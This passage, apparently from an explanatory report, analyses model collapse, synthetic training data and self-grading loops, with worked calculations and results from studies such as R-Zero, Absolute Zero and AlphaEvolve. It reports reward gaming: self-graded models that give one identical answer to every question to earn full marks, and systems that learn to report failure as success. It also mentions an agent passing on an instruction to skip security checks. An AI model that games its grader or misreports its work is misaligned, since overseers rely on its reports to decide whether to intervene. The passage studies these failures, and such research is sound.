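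Alemohammad and colleagues studied images, and trained every generation from scratch. One series of models, using an image generator called StyleGAN2, learned from photographs of faces. Another, using a diffusion model, learned from handwritten digits. The researchers measured quality by precision, the share of generated images that could pass for real ones, and variety by recall, the share of the real images' range that the model could still produce. They compared three kinds of loop:

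- With only synthetic data, quality and variety both fell. A faint cross-hatched pattern in the generated faces became stronger over nine generations, and the digits were illegible by the tenth.
- With a fixed set of real images added to each generation's training data, the decline was slower but still happened.
- With enough new real images in each generation, quality and variety held up, and the result didn't depend on how good the first model was.

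They also tested the common practice of keeping only an image model's best pictures, or choosing a setting that makes it stay close to typical examples. In the digit experiment this kept the images readable, but variety fell faster, until the model produced what looked like a single set of ten digits. Alemohammad and colleagues count hand-picking as a form of the same bias, so a person who reviews every image and approves only the most convincing ones could speed up the loss of variety while believing that quality was under control.

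The review *When AI Eats Itself* (2024) questions whether the third result is a solution, describing both fixed and fresh real data as "only temporary relief". Its reason is mostly practical, as good real data is often scarce and the right balance is therefore hard to maintain. That is a fair warning about supply, but it doesn't contradict the finding that enough fresh data stops the decline.

### Keeping the real data

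In the bell-curve loop, each generation discards its predecessors' data. The best-known reply to the collapse results, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) by Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, argues that developers usually keep their old data and add to it. The paper calls discarding the old data "replacement" and adding to it "accumulation", and works out the effect of each in linear regression, where a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of its inputs.

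The same reasoning works for a simple average. Suppose each new batch of data contains a random error, independent of the others, whose square averages v. Under replacement, the new model's error is the old model's error plus the error in the new batch. The expected squared error is v after one generation, 2v after two and tv after t.

Under accumulation, generation i trains on a pool of i batches. The earlier batches average out to the previous model's estimate, and the new batch is centred on that estimate as well, so the only thing that can move the fit is the new batch's random error. That batch makes up 1/i of the pool, so it moves the fit by 1/i of its error and adds v/i² to the expected squared error. The total after t generations is

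$$v\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{t^2}\right)<\frac{\pi^2}{6}\,v\approx 1.64\,v$$

| Generation | Squared error under replacement | Squared error under accumulation | Real data in the accumulated pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00v | 1.00v | 100% |
| 2 | 2.00v | 1.25v | 50% |
| 5 | 5.00v | 1.46v | 20% |
| 10 | 10.00v | 1.55v | 10% |
| 100 | 100.00v | 1.63v | 1% |

The error never exceeds 1.65v, even though the real data's share of the pool approaches zero. Old errors persist across generations, as they do under replacement, but new errors shrink fast enough that their sum stays finite.

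Gerstgrasser's team found the same contrast in small language models with up to 126 million parameters. Test loss rose over the generations when they replaced the data but not when they accumulated it. (Their "real" data was TinyStories, children's stories written by larger language models, so "real" only means data from outside the loop.) They saw a similar pattern in models that generate molecular structures and images.

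The drawback of accumulation is that generation 100 trains on 100 times as much data as the first. *Collapse or Thrive?* (2024), by Joshua Kazdan and colleagues, including Schaeffer, tested a compromise that keeps all the data but trains each generation on a fixed-size sample of it. Performance declined slowly, without the runaway losses of replacement.

The best model in the table is the first one, which is less encouraging for self-improvement. Accumulation limits the damage from unchecked synthetic data, but in this calculation the data never improves the model, so a developer would do better to stop after one generation.

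### Strong collapse, and what "collapse" means

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024), by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues, offers a counter-reply by examining growth in the amount of data instead of the number of generations. For regression on a mixture of real and synthetic data, they find that even 1% synthetic data can keep the error from falling below a certain level, however large the training set becomes.

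Estimating an average again shows why. Suppose 99% of the samples are real and 1% come from a generator whose mean is wrong by one standard deviation. As the number of samples grows, the estimate's error approaches 0.01 standard deviations, a squared error of 0.0001. Ten thousand real samples alone would give the same expected squared error, and a million would make it 100 times smaller, but enlarging the mixture can't bring it below 0.0001 while 1% of the samples come from that generator. If the generator's mean were wrong by only a tenth as much, this limit would be 100 times lower.

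The two results are therefore compatible. Gerstgrasser's team showed that error stays bounded over many generations when data accumulates, and Dohmatob's team showed that it may never reach zero, however much data there is. This error floor matters most to developers who expect each large increase in data to bring another improvement. It depends on the synthetic share of the data and the generator's error both staying fixed. Dohmatob's team also found that larger models can make the effect worse up to a point, beyond which extra size may reduce it but not remove it.

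The finding is easy to overstate. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* describes collapse as "highly sensitive to even minimal synthetic fractions" but doesn't explain how large the effect is. In the example above, the error was a hundredth of a standard deviation. An error that size could matter a great deal to a physicist, but it is far less severe than the jackrabbit output.

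In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues count eight definitions in the literature, some of which conflict. The accumulation column in the table gives different answers under different definitions:

- If collapse means that error grows without limit, the column shows no collapse.
- If it means that the expected distance from the real data grows with each generation, which is how Alemohammad and colleagues define their "MAD" process, the column does qualify, although the growth soon becomes negligible.
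- If it means any lasting loss compared with real data alone, the column qualifies from the second generation.
- If it means that rare cases vanish, the answer is no, because the original examples are still in the pool.

Much of the apparent disagreement about whether real data "prevents" collapse comes from this problem with the definitions. Schaeffer and colleagues also weigh studies by how closely their conditions match real development, and conclude that developers can easily avoid several of the most alarming scenarios. Schaeffer helped write the accumulation paper, so he isn't a neutral judge, but his involvement doesn't change the problem with the definitions.

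### Synthetic data in large training runs

Developers already deliberately train large language models on a good deal of synthetic text. Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a 14-billion-parameter model whose training mixture was about 40% synthetic data and another 15% rewritten web pages. Phi-4 beat its larger teacher model, GPT-4o, on science and mathematics questions. But when its developers tried training on synthetic data alone, the models did worse on tests of factual knowledge and made up more facts. This is roughly what one would expect, because generated text can explain and rearrange what the generator has learned but can't supply new facts.

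The most systematic comparison is *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), for which Feiyang Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 language models. Their synthetic text was either paraphrased web pages or textbook-style material that a model had written from scratch.

Training on paraphrases alone was no faster than training on ordinary web text, but with large amounts of data, a mixture of one-third paraphrases and two-thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster. Training on textbook-style data alone gave notably worse results on many kinds of text. Generators larger than about 8 billion parameters didn't reliably produce better training data.

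Kang's team describe their results as mixed evidence on model collapse. They saw no sign of it with paraphrases, but mixtures containing textbook-style text showed some of the patterns that the theory predicts. Contact with outside data may explain the difference, because a paraphrase takes its content from a page that the generator didn't write. But the experiment covered only one round of training. In a loop, one of the new models would generate the next round's data, and errors that were harmless in one round could build up over ten.

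These results are also weak evidence about unchecked output, because the developers carefully chose, prompted and filtered their data. But the results do rule out the idea that synthetic text is harmful just because a model wrote it.

### If the outside signal vanishes

Recursive self-improvement raises a harder version of the question. A developer with an archive of human text can keep using it, but a system that improved itself for long enough might come to depend almost entirely on its own output. An earlier version of Zenil's paper claimed to prove that this system must degenerate:

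1. As the system becomes autonomous, the share of new real data in each generation's training set, α, falls towards zero.
2. Each generation learns from a finite sample and makes a new random error.
3. Real data pulls the model back towards the truth. As α approaches zero this pull disappears, and the errors accumulate as a random walk.
4. Finite samples also lose rare cases, and training on a model's own output can't recover information about the world that the model has lost.
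5. So the model drifts away from reality and loses variety.

The third step rests on a simple equation. If e is the error in the model's estimate of some average, then

$$e_{t+1}=(1-\alpha)\,e_t+\xi_t$$

where ξ is the new random error. If the square of ξ averages v, the expected squared error settles at v/(1−(1−α)²). That is about 5v when 10% of the data is new and real, and 50v when 1% is. At zero it never settles.

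The calculation assumes that each generation adds an error of the same size. That assumption fails when data accumulates, because each new batch counts for less, and the error stays bounded even without new real data. The first step is also doubtful, because a system that works without people isn't necessarily isolated. It could still run programs, make measurements and query the world.

Zenil has since withdrawn the claim that a model must degenerate as the outside share of its training data approaches zero. The current version makes the more modest argument that a model trained on unlimited amounts of its own output, and copying it perfectly, would not change. With finite samples, it may drift or lose variety. Neither is improvement, so a self-improving loop needs a criterion that the model's own beliefs don't determine. This can be a proof checker, the rules of a game or a laboratory measurement,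 none of which requires a person.

The fourth step is sound, but a system can have information without being able to use it. The rules of chess contain everything needed to work out the best move, yet most people who know the rules play badly. Zenil demonstrates this with 48 hidden programs, each producing a string of ones and zeros. He gave several prediction methods the same 16 digits and used them to predict the next 64. A small neural network trained on those digits got 54% right, hardly better than guessing. Methods that searched through candidate programs improved as he let them consider longer programs, and the best reached 75%. They improved without new data, so a system can get better for a while by making better use of the information it already has.

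A second experiment compared one closed loop with two open loops. Each started with eight true digits and added one digit to its evidence in each of 14 cycles. In the closed loop, the new digit came from the system's current best guess at the program. In the first open loop, the hidden program supplied the true digit at a random position. In the second, the system selected the position it was least certain about and received the true digit there.

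| Loop | Accuracy on the next 64 digits | Hidden programs identified |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 53.8% | 2.1% |
| True digit at a random position | 99.0% | 87.5% |
| True digit at the most uncertain position | 100% | 100% |

All three loops agreed perfectly with the evidence they had accepted. In the closed loop, this agreement was uninformative because the system had generated most of the evidence itself. A developer who monitored only this agreement couldn't have known which loop was learning and which was making no progress.

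The experiment is much weaker evidence about real systems than the contrast in the table suggests. The closed loop stayed almost exactly where it started and didn't degenerate. The outside source, which Zenil calls a verifier, supplied new facts but never checked an answer, and it isn't surprising that a system with more facts predicts better. The true program was always among the candidates, the source was never wrong, and no language model took part in the loop. Zenil separately measured 26 existing language models, but he didn't train any of them on its own output.

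### Loss of quality and loss of safety

In all of these experiments, data from outside the loop slows or stops the decline, even if nobody reads the output. People matter more earlier, because someone has to know which data is real. Shumailov and colleagues point out that nobody has a reliable way to track model-written text across the internet. They think developers who collected their data before such text became common may have a lasting advantage, and they suggest that companies share information about where data comes from.

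The experiments measured how well models predicted text, drew faces or estimated averages. None tested whether a model kept its goals, refused dangerous requests or accepted correction. The loss of rare cases is the finding most relevant to safety. Shumailov and colleagues note that rare events often matter most to marginalised groups. A model's training may also include only a few examples of how to behave in an unusual emergency. If those examples disappeared first, behaviour could become less safe while the average score barely changed. The mathematics makes this plausible, but these studies didn't test it.

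Collapse could even make a runaway loop less likely, because a system that gets worse with each generation can't keep improving. Chen and colleagues list it among the current limits on open-ended self-improvement. But it would be unwise to rely on collapse for protection, since developers have strong commercial reasons to prevent it, and keeping old data to help do so is cheap. A loop that avoided collapse could keep getting more capable while passing on a flaw, just as the editing agent in Hyperagents passed on its instruction to skip security checks.

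## What happens when a model grades its own work?

A checker that discards bad output can reduce the number of mistakes a loop trains on, and the cheapest checker is the model itself.

Suppose a share p of the model's answers are right, and the checker accepts right answers with probability a and wrong answers with probability b. The share of right answers among those it accepts is

$$\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}$$

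If 60% of a model's answers are right and the checker accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, the accepted set is 82% right. If it instead accepts 95% of the wrong ones, the accepted set is 59% right, slightly worse than with no filter. Filtering multiplies the odds of a right answer by the acceptance rate for right answers divided by the rate for wrong ones, so it helps only if the first rate is higher. Strictness alone doesn't help, because a checker that accepts one answer in a hundred, whether right or wrong, produces a much smaller training set of the same quality.

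Repeated filtering helps less than it would if b stayed constant, because each round removes the wrong answers that the checker recognises and leaves the ones it doesn't. With a = 0.9 and b fixed at 0.3, each round would triple the odds in this formula, so the accepted set would be 93% right after two rounds and 98% after three.

Suppose the 40% of wrong answers consist of 30% blunders, of which the checker accepts a tenth, and 10% that contain a mistake the checker shares and always accepts. It still accepts 90% of right answers. If each new model reproduces the mix of answers in its training set and the checker never changes, the loop runs like this:

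| Round | Right answers | Answers with the shared mistake | Answers the checker accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 10% | 67% |
| 1 | 81% | 15% | 88% |
| 2 | 83% | 17% | 91% |
| 5 | 78% | 22% | 92% |
| 10 | 68% | 32% | 93% |
| 20 | 42% | 58% | 96% |

In this invented example, accuracy peaks after two rounds and by the fourteenth is lower than at the start, while the checker's approval rises throughout. Accuracy falls because the checker accepts the shared mistake slightly more often than a right answer. If it accepted both 90% of the time, accuracy would level off at 86%. Pu and colleagues note that in self-improving systems, too, acceptance scores can rise while correctness by an outside measure falls.

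### Why it can work at all

A model may be able to recognise errors it has just made because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Filling in a Sudoku grid, for example, takes much longer than checking it, and many problems in mathematics and programming are similar. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) expect self-grading to supply a useful training signal as long as the gap stays positive in each round.

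In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Yuda Song and colleagues measure the gap as the improvement in a model's output when the model's own scores decide which answers count. In the first example above, that is 22 percentage points. One version of the gap grew steadily with the computing power used to train the model. There was almost no gap on trivia questions. A model that has the wrong year for a treaty will rely on the same faulty memory when it checks its answer. The gap closed within two or three rounds of self-training.

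*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang et al., 2024) describes the effect of such training as "sharpening." The model concentrates its probability on answers it already rates highly. It learns to produce in one attempt what it could previously find only by making many attempts and choosing among them.

Suppose a model faces 100 questions. On 70 of them, its most common answer is right, and it gives that answer 75% of the time. On the other 30, its most common answer is wrong, and it answers correctly only 15% of the time. Its average accuracy is 57%. If training makes it give its most common answer every time, accuracy rises to 70% and stays there, but the model now gets those 30 questions wrong on every attempt.

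*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that with majority voting, the probability of the model's most likely answer converges to 1 as training proceeds, whether or not that answer is correct.

In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, on its own majority votes and tested it on six sets of competition problems. Its average accuracy rose from 25.7% to 33.0%. But the share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 54.8% to 47.1%, so it had become more reliable on some problems and lost others that it used to solve occasionally. Training on verified answers raised accuracy to 38.9% and left the share solved at least once almost unchanged, at 55.5%. The loss matters more in a loop than in a single round of training, because the next round would need to learn from those rare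 correct solutions.

### From self-marking to self-set questions

The best-known early loop of this kind comes from *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), by Weizhe Yuan and colleagues at Meta. They started with a model trained on a modest number of human examples. The model wrote several answers to each new request and scored each out of five, and they trained it to prefer its highest-scoring answers to its lowest-scoring ones. The new version wrote and scored the next batch. The grader therefore changed along with the writer, whereas in Constitutional AI it stayed fixed during training. Chen and colleagues call this the first widely noted training loop that was genuinely recursive, and trace the characteristic failure of such loops to it.

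Over three versions, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on a standard set of requests rose from about 10% to 20%, as judged by another AI model. AI judges tend to favour long answers, and the model's answers more than doubled in length over those versions, so some of the gain may come from padding. Jason Weston, one of the researchers, later co-wrote the case for "co-improvement".

The next step was to do without human questions. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of one model. The Challenger writes problems and earns a reward when they lie near the limit of what the Solver can do. The Solver attempts each problem many times, and its majority answer becomes the label for its training. (Absolute Zero, a related system, runs code to check answers instead.)

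Huang and colleagues report that a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, gained 6.49 points on mathematics tests and 7.54 on general reasoning. A larger, 8-billion-parameter version gained 3.81 points on general reasoning after three rounds. The training used no human-written problems, and the gains were measured on outside tests.

However, the Solver's attempts disagree on problems near the limit of its ability, and a majority vote is least reliable when they disagree. The labels therefore become less accurate as the Challenger gets better at producing such problems. According to VentureBeat, label accuracy fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third, when more than a third of the problems rewarded the Solver for a wrong answer.

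The problems were getting harder, so this decline doesn't mean that the Solver was getting worse. The percentages are also less reliable than they look. Problems that a model has just invented have no answer key, so a stronger language model served as the reference, and its mistakes affect the figures. Even so, one of the researchers acknowledged to VentureBeat that falling label quality is a fundamental problem for this approach, and described R-Zero as a proof of concept.

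A follow-up, *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), keeps R-Zero's loop but shows the Challenger a few human-written examples. It also adds human-written problems to the pool and trains the Solver on the pool's medium-difficulty problems. People supply examples but don't review anything the loop produces.

The problems a model sets for itself can also become too similar. Chen and colleagues cite work in which the question-writer settles on a narrow range of problems that earn reward, leaving the solver little new to learn. They also cite a self-play study that found training collapses by default if either the data filter or the reward loses its connection to reality.

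Improvement can last longer than three rounds, though. *MM-Zero* (2026) applies a similar method to models that interpret images, and average accuracy was still rising after the fifth round. The loop uses no human data, but it includes programs that turn the model's code into pictures, and whether the code runs doesn't depend on the model's judgment. The result is therefore weaker evidence for self-grading alone than it might seem.

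### When agreement stops tracking truth

Shafayat and colleagues, who also used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ran a majority-vote loop long enough to see it fail. At each step, the model attempted each of 16 mathematics problems 32 times and graded its answers by majority vote. The researchers trained a second model in the same way but with real answer keys, then tested both on competition problems from outside the training data.

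At first, the self-graded model did about as well as the model with answer keys. Their best scores were roughly equal on two of the three training sets, and on all three the self-graded model's best score was about double its starting score. This is evidence that self-grading can produce improvement.

The third training set, DAPO, contains about 17,000 harder problems. On this set, the self-graded model peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the final score of the model trained with answer keys, and then got much worse, while the model with answer keys kept improving slowly. The self-graded model's score for its own work jumped as its accuracy on the outside tests collapsed. When the researchers read the output, they found strings of nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. The same kind of collapse happened on one of the easier sets after more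 than two passes through the data.

The score rewards agreement among the model's attempts, and the surest way to agree is to give the same answer to every question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model with 3 billion parameters that did this after training on science questions. On a question about the amount of sucrose needed to make a solution, the model correctly calculated 68.4 grams and then gave its final answer as 0. On another, about the maximum speed of a wheel, it derived the correct formula and again answered 0. Every attempt earned full marks because they all gave the same answer.

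A loop in this state is unlikely to recover by itself. If every attempt scores 1, none is above or below the average, so the grades don't push the model away from its habit. Training still penalizes the model for departing from the original model, but this penalty was very weak in Shafayat's experiments.

Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping training early. The developer can use a small set of problems with known answers to detect when accuracy has peaked, and keep the version from that point. This takes little extra work and should work well for mathematics. However, the most important decision, when to stop, then depends on the known answers rather than the model's own grades.

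### The mistakes a model is surest of

The collapse into a single answer is easy to spot once someone reads the output. A loop can also strengthen ordinary, plausible mistakes. Chen and colleagues call this a self-confirming loop and attribute it to shared weights, because a generator and a checker that are the same model tend to have the same biases.

Tan and colleagues measured how this happens. Suppose that in eight attempts at the counting problem from the first section, five give the wrong answer, 142, and three give the right one, 130. A majority vote grades the wrong attempts 1 and the right ones 0, the reverse of the correct grades. The average error in the grades is therefore 1, the worst possible. If the five had been right and the three wrong, the average error would have been 0.

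More generally, let m be the share of attempts that give the majority answer and t the share that give the true one. When the majority is wrong, the average error is m + t. So for a given share of right attempts, the grades are worse, and training on them does more damage, when the model's wrong attempts agree on one answer than when they are scattered across several.

One way to soften the grade is to give each attempt a score equal to the share of attempts that agree with it. In the bad case, the wrong attempts get 5/8 and the right ones 3/8, so the average error falls from 1 to 0.625. But in the good case, it rises from 0 to 0.375. Whether softening reduces the error overall depends on how often the majority is wrong.

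Tan's team corrupted correct grades on 375,000 arithmetic problems in controlled ways to find out which grading errors do the most harm. More error slowed learning and eventually made training collapse. For the same total amount of error, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones. This makes sense, because a false reward teaches the model a mistake instead of just wasting a chance to learn. Self-grading loops drift towards false rewards. Tying the grades closely to the model's own confidence helped when the majority answer was right and hurt when it was wrong.

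Their main experiment compared several sources of grades on Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Source of grades | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| Verified answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |
| The model judges its own answers | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Share of attempts that agree | 27.1% | 31.6% |
| The model's confidence | 33.7% | 48.3% |
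| Two versions of the model combined | 37.5% | 52.8% |

Asking the model directly whether its answers were right gave the worst result, roughly halving its accuracy. Grading by the model's confidence gave about the same result as voting, and it also narrowed the range of problems the model solved. The softened grade did worse than a plain majority vote, despite its theoretical advantage.

These experiments used a fairly small model on mathematics, where researchers could compare its grades with the truth. Larger models may judge themselves better. But self-grading matters most where no answer key exists, and the drift would be much harder to see there. The extreme cases Chen and colleagues describe include systems that learn to report failure as success. This may be the most worrying case for safety, since people rely on a system's account of its own work when they decide whether to intervene.

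### Does a second AI judge help?

If the trouble comes from a checker that shares the generator's mistakes, the natural remedy is a different checker. Tan's team tried a modest form of this by training two versions of the model on different sets of problems. They pooled the two versions' answers to produce the grades, gave less weight to answers on which the two disagreed, and then merged the two into a single model. This came within 1.4 points of training on verified answers and beat majority voting by 4.5 points (last row of the table). Removing the second version hurt performance more than removing any other part they tested. Performance also kept improving as they increased the number of unlabelled problems from 8,000 to about a million.

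Two versions of one model are not very independent, so it is encouraging that even this much difference helped. But both would probably share any misconception the original model had, and pooling their votes would then confirm it.

Models from different developers ought to differ more. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues examined how much they differ. Simple agreement is a poor measure, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be wrong on only 1% of questions, and would choose the same wrong option even less often. Goel's team therefore measured how far the models' agreement exceeds what their accuracy would predict.

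"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" found that AI judges give higher marks to models that make mistakes similar to their own, even after allowing for differences in ability. It also found that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable. If this trend continues, individual AI judges will improve, but combining them will help less and less. Mistakes may be growing more alike partly because developers train models on much of the same text with similar methods.

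The filtering formula shows what overlap costs. In the first example, one judge raised the odds of a right answer to 9 to 2, or 82%. What a second judge adds depends only on how it treats the answers that got past the first:

- A judge with the same acceptance rates but unrelated errors triples the odds again, which makes the accepted set 93% right.
- A judge that accepts 90% of the remaining right answers and 60% of the remaining wrong ones raises the figure to 87%.
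- A judge that makes exactly the same decisions as the first leaves it at 82%.

A weaker judge can therefore be more useful than a stronger one. If the weaker judge accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and its errors are unrelated to the first judge's, then 90% of the answers that both judges accept are right.

A test by Chen and colleagues suggests that many models can share the same errors. The test, SoundnessBench, contains 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from submissions to a leading machine-learning conference, along with human reviewers' scores for soundness. The twelve leading models tested generally overrated the soundness of the proposals. A vote among the twelve would not remove an error that most of them share. This is a problem for a loop that is supposed to choose its own research, although human reviewers also disagree a great deal about which proposals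 are sound.

### Rereading without retraining

In a simpler kind of self-checking, which involves no training, a person repeatedly asks a model to criticise and improve its answer. According to the research summarised in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, such refinement tends to level off after a few rounds, and without outside feedback models often fail to correct their reasoning and sometimes make it worse. Chen and colleagues describe a study of literary translation by nine models in which revision mostly improved fluency, style and terminology, with smaller and less consistent improvements in faithfulness to the original.

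In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) ran 144 ten-round sequences using three small commercial models on tasks involving arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection. In half the sequences, the model saw only its own previous output. In the other half, it also received one outside check, such as a calculation or a fact, in the third round.

Without the outside check, the amount of text that changed from one round to the next fell by 55% between the early and late rounds. The drop ranged from 37% to 84% across models. Accuracy on the arithmetic and code tasks stayed level or declined slightly. After the outside check, the amount of change rose by 28%.

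The study is weaker evidence that a loop needs outside verification than Chen and colleagues suggest when they treat it as a direct demonstration. Its main measure is how much the wording changed, and a model that has found the right answer should stop changing it. DeVilling considered this objection and found that the pattern persisted in cases that still had room for improvement. But a 28% rise in rewriting after the outside check doesn't show that the answers became more accurate. The instructions also told the models not to add new information except at the checking step, which would itself discourage useful changes.

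The more reliable finding is that ten rounds of self-criticism didn't make the checkable answers more accurate. Because the models' weights never changed, a sequence could stagnate but couldn't affect the next task, as it would in a training loop. The study therefore can't show whether errors compound in such a loop.

### The theorem that self-checking is enough

So far the evidence suggests that self-grading works for a while and then stalls or fails. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer the strongest theoretical case on the other side in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*. They agree that errors grow exponentially in an unchecked loop without enough real data. But they add a step that filters outputs by the model's internal confidence scores, and prove limits on the error that hold for finite samples. They conclude that self-verification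 alone can prevent collapse, even if all the training data is synthetic.

If their conditions hold in practice, the claim that every loop without outside data must decay is wrong. That would also matter commercially, because good real data is scarce and confidence scores cost almost nothing.

Confidence can filter out bad output only if good output tends to score higher, which is the requirement that a exceed b. Fu's team doesn't need an outside judge, but the model's scores must already be informative about quality. Tan's results show that such scores can be informative on average and still be badly wrong about particular mistakes.

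Confidence filtering can also speed up decline if the rule is too crude. In the bell curve example from the previous section, if each generation keeps only the 90% of samples that its model considers most likely, it discards those farthest from the centre and removes about 38% of the variance. After ten generations, less than 1% of the original variance remains, even with unlimited samples. This doesn't contradict the theorem, but it shows that not every form of confidence filtering is safe.

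Preventing collapse isn't the same as improving, either. A model that was no better after a hundred generations than at the start would still have avoided collapse. The theorem and the experiments also cover different training methods. A filter only selects from what the model happens to write, while reinforcement learning searches for whatever scores well. Shafayat's model collapsed because it learned to get full marks, and a proof about filtering doesn't rule out that kind of failure.

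*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2026) analyses what happens when an outside verifier, which could be a person or a better model, checks the model's output instead. It proves that, in linear regression, this can prevent collapse and improve the model in the short term. In the long run, however, the model converges on the verifier's estimate, which may be wrong. If the verifier's estimate of average height is 170 centimetres and the true figure is 172, the model ends up near 170.

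This result applies to both human and automatic verifiers. An outside verifier pulls the model towards a fixed point, which can make the model better or worse. A model that verifies its own work has no fixed point, because the point shifts whenever the model changes.

An outside verifier can also do harm if it has only a small, unrepresentative part of the real data, as a single hospital might, because it then selects in a biased way. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*. For example, a hospital that rarely treats children could discard accurate synthetic records of childhood disease because they differ from its own patients' records, and the next model would then learn even less about children than the last.

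## Can tests, proofs and simulators replace a human judge?

A proof checker or a program that runs code can check millions of answers a day, and its results don't depend on how confident the model is. Training loops that use such checks are the strongest evidence for removing human graders, because several have produced large improvements without any human grading. The best-known early example comes from board games.

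### Games, where the rules decide

In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone. It began by playing random moves against itself. For each move, a neural network suggested candidates and a search looked ahead from the promising ones, which usually found a better move than the network alone. After each game, the training software adjusted the network to favour the moves the search had chosen and to predict who had won. The improved network then guided a stronger search, which gave it better moves to learn from.

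AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, one of the best chess programs of the time, after about four hours of training on thousands of specialised processors. In a 100-game match it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Critics thought the conditions handicapped Stockfish, but AlphaZero later won a fairer match of 1,000 games by 155 wins to 6.

No human had to judge AlphaZero's chess moves, because checkmate is by definition a win and a program can detect it without error by applying the rules. The check also took almost no computation, and AlphaZero had no way to change it. Few tasks outside games have all these advantages.

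A program trained with a perfect check can still have a serious weakness. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, a Go program that learned by playing against itself and plays better than any human. The opponent won more than nine games in ten, although it loses to ordinary amateurs. KataGo's training games were scored correctly, but they hadn't prepared it for the opponent's style of play.

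### Programs that run code

For language models, the closest equivalent to a rule book is a computer that runs their programs. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which one model sets and solves programming puzzles, and a Python interpreter checks the answers.

The model can be given three kinds of puzzle about a program, such as one that doubles every number in a list and adds up the results. In the first, it gets the program and the list 1, 2, 3 and has to predict the output, 12. In the second, it gets the program and the output and has to find a list that produces it, so a list containing only 6 is also correct. In the third, it gets some inputs and outputs and has to write the program. Python then tests its attempt on new examples, so it can't succeed by memorising the ones it was given.

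When the model sets a puzzle, its reward is zero if it always solves the puzzle or never does. Otherwise the reward is 1 minus its success rate, so a puzzle it solves in two attempts out of eight gives a reward of 0.75. Because Python computes the answers, harder puzzles don't make the answer key less accurate, whereas in R-Zero they did.

The loop began with one program that returns its input unchanged. It raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on outside tests of programming and mathematics from 40.2 to 50.4. This was 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model, although those models had trained on thousands of problems that people had selected. Most of the gain was in mathematics, where the average rose from 23.9 to 39.1. But the model had already learned from a great deal of human text and code, so "zero data" describes only the extra training. Some of the tests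 are also very small, including a 30-problem contest on which the score went from one right answer to three.

A version based on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B occasionally wrote disturbing passages in its reasoning, which Zhao and colleagues called an "uh-oh moment" and took as a reason for more safety work. Code execution also missed these passages, because Python compares only the answers, so disturbing reasoning that ends in the right number is still scored as correct.

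### Useful discoveries

AlphaEvolve applies automatic checks to problems that people want solved for their own sake. The user describes the problem and supplies a starting program and an evaluator program that scores candidates. Google's Gemini models suggest changes to the higher-scoring candidates. The evaluator runs the new versions, and the best become the starting points for further changes.

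Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports the following results:

- A scheduling rule for data centres recovers 0.7% of Google's computing power worldwide.
- A faster way to divide up a large matrix multiplication sped up one of Gemini's core routines by 23% and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.
- A new algorithm multiplies two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, which improved on a method from 1969.
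- On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution about 75% of the time and improved on it in 20% of cases.

AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so the saving in Gemini's training time is a small but real case of recursive self-improvement. The saving was small because other steps take up most of the training time. A 23% speed-up that saves 1% overall implies that the routine took up about a twentieth of the total. Halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1%.

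The mathematician Terence Tao and three co-authors later tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports that it matched the best known results in most cases and improved several. One problem concerned the smallest set that contains a line in every direction, in a finite version of space. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction, a second AI system proved a formula for its size, and AlphaProof turned the argument into a formal proof that software could check. In four dimensions, the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians had to check it by hand.

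### How good does the check have to be?

Outside games and formal proofs, most checks make mistakes. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, work out how many a loop can tolerate. They consider a model that learns to sort examples into two classes from labels that another model produced. Let ε be the share of wrong labels. As in the filtering formula from the previous section, the checker keeps right labels with probability a and wrong ones with probability b. With unlimited data, the new model learns the correct rule if

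$$\varepsilon<\frac{1}{1+b/a}$$

This condition means that the checker keeps more right labels than wrong ones, or (1−ε)a > εb. Above the threshold, the new model learns the exact opposite of the right rule.

| Checker | Right labels kept | Wrong labels kept | Highest error rate the loop can tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Slightly favours mistakes | 90% | 95% | 49% |
| Weak | 90% | 60% | 60% |
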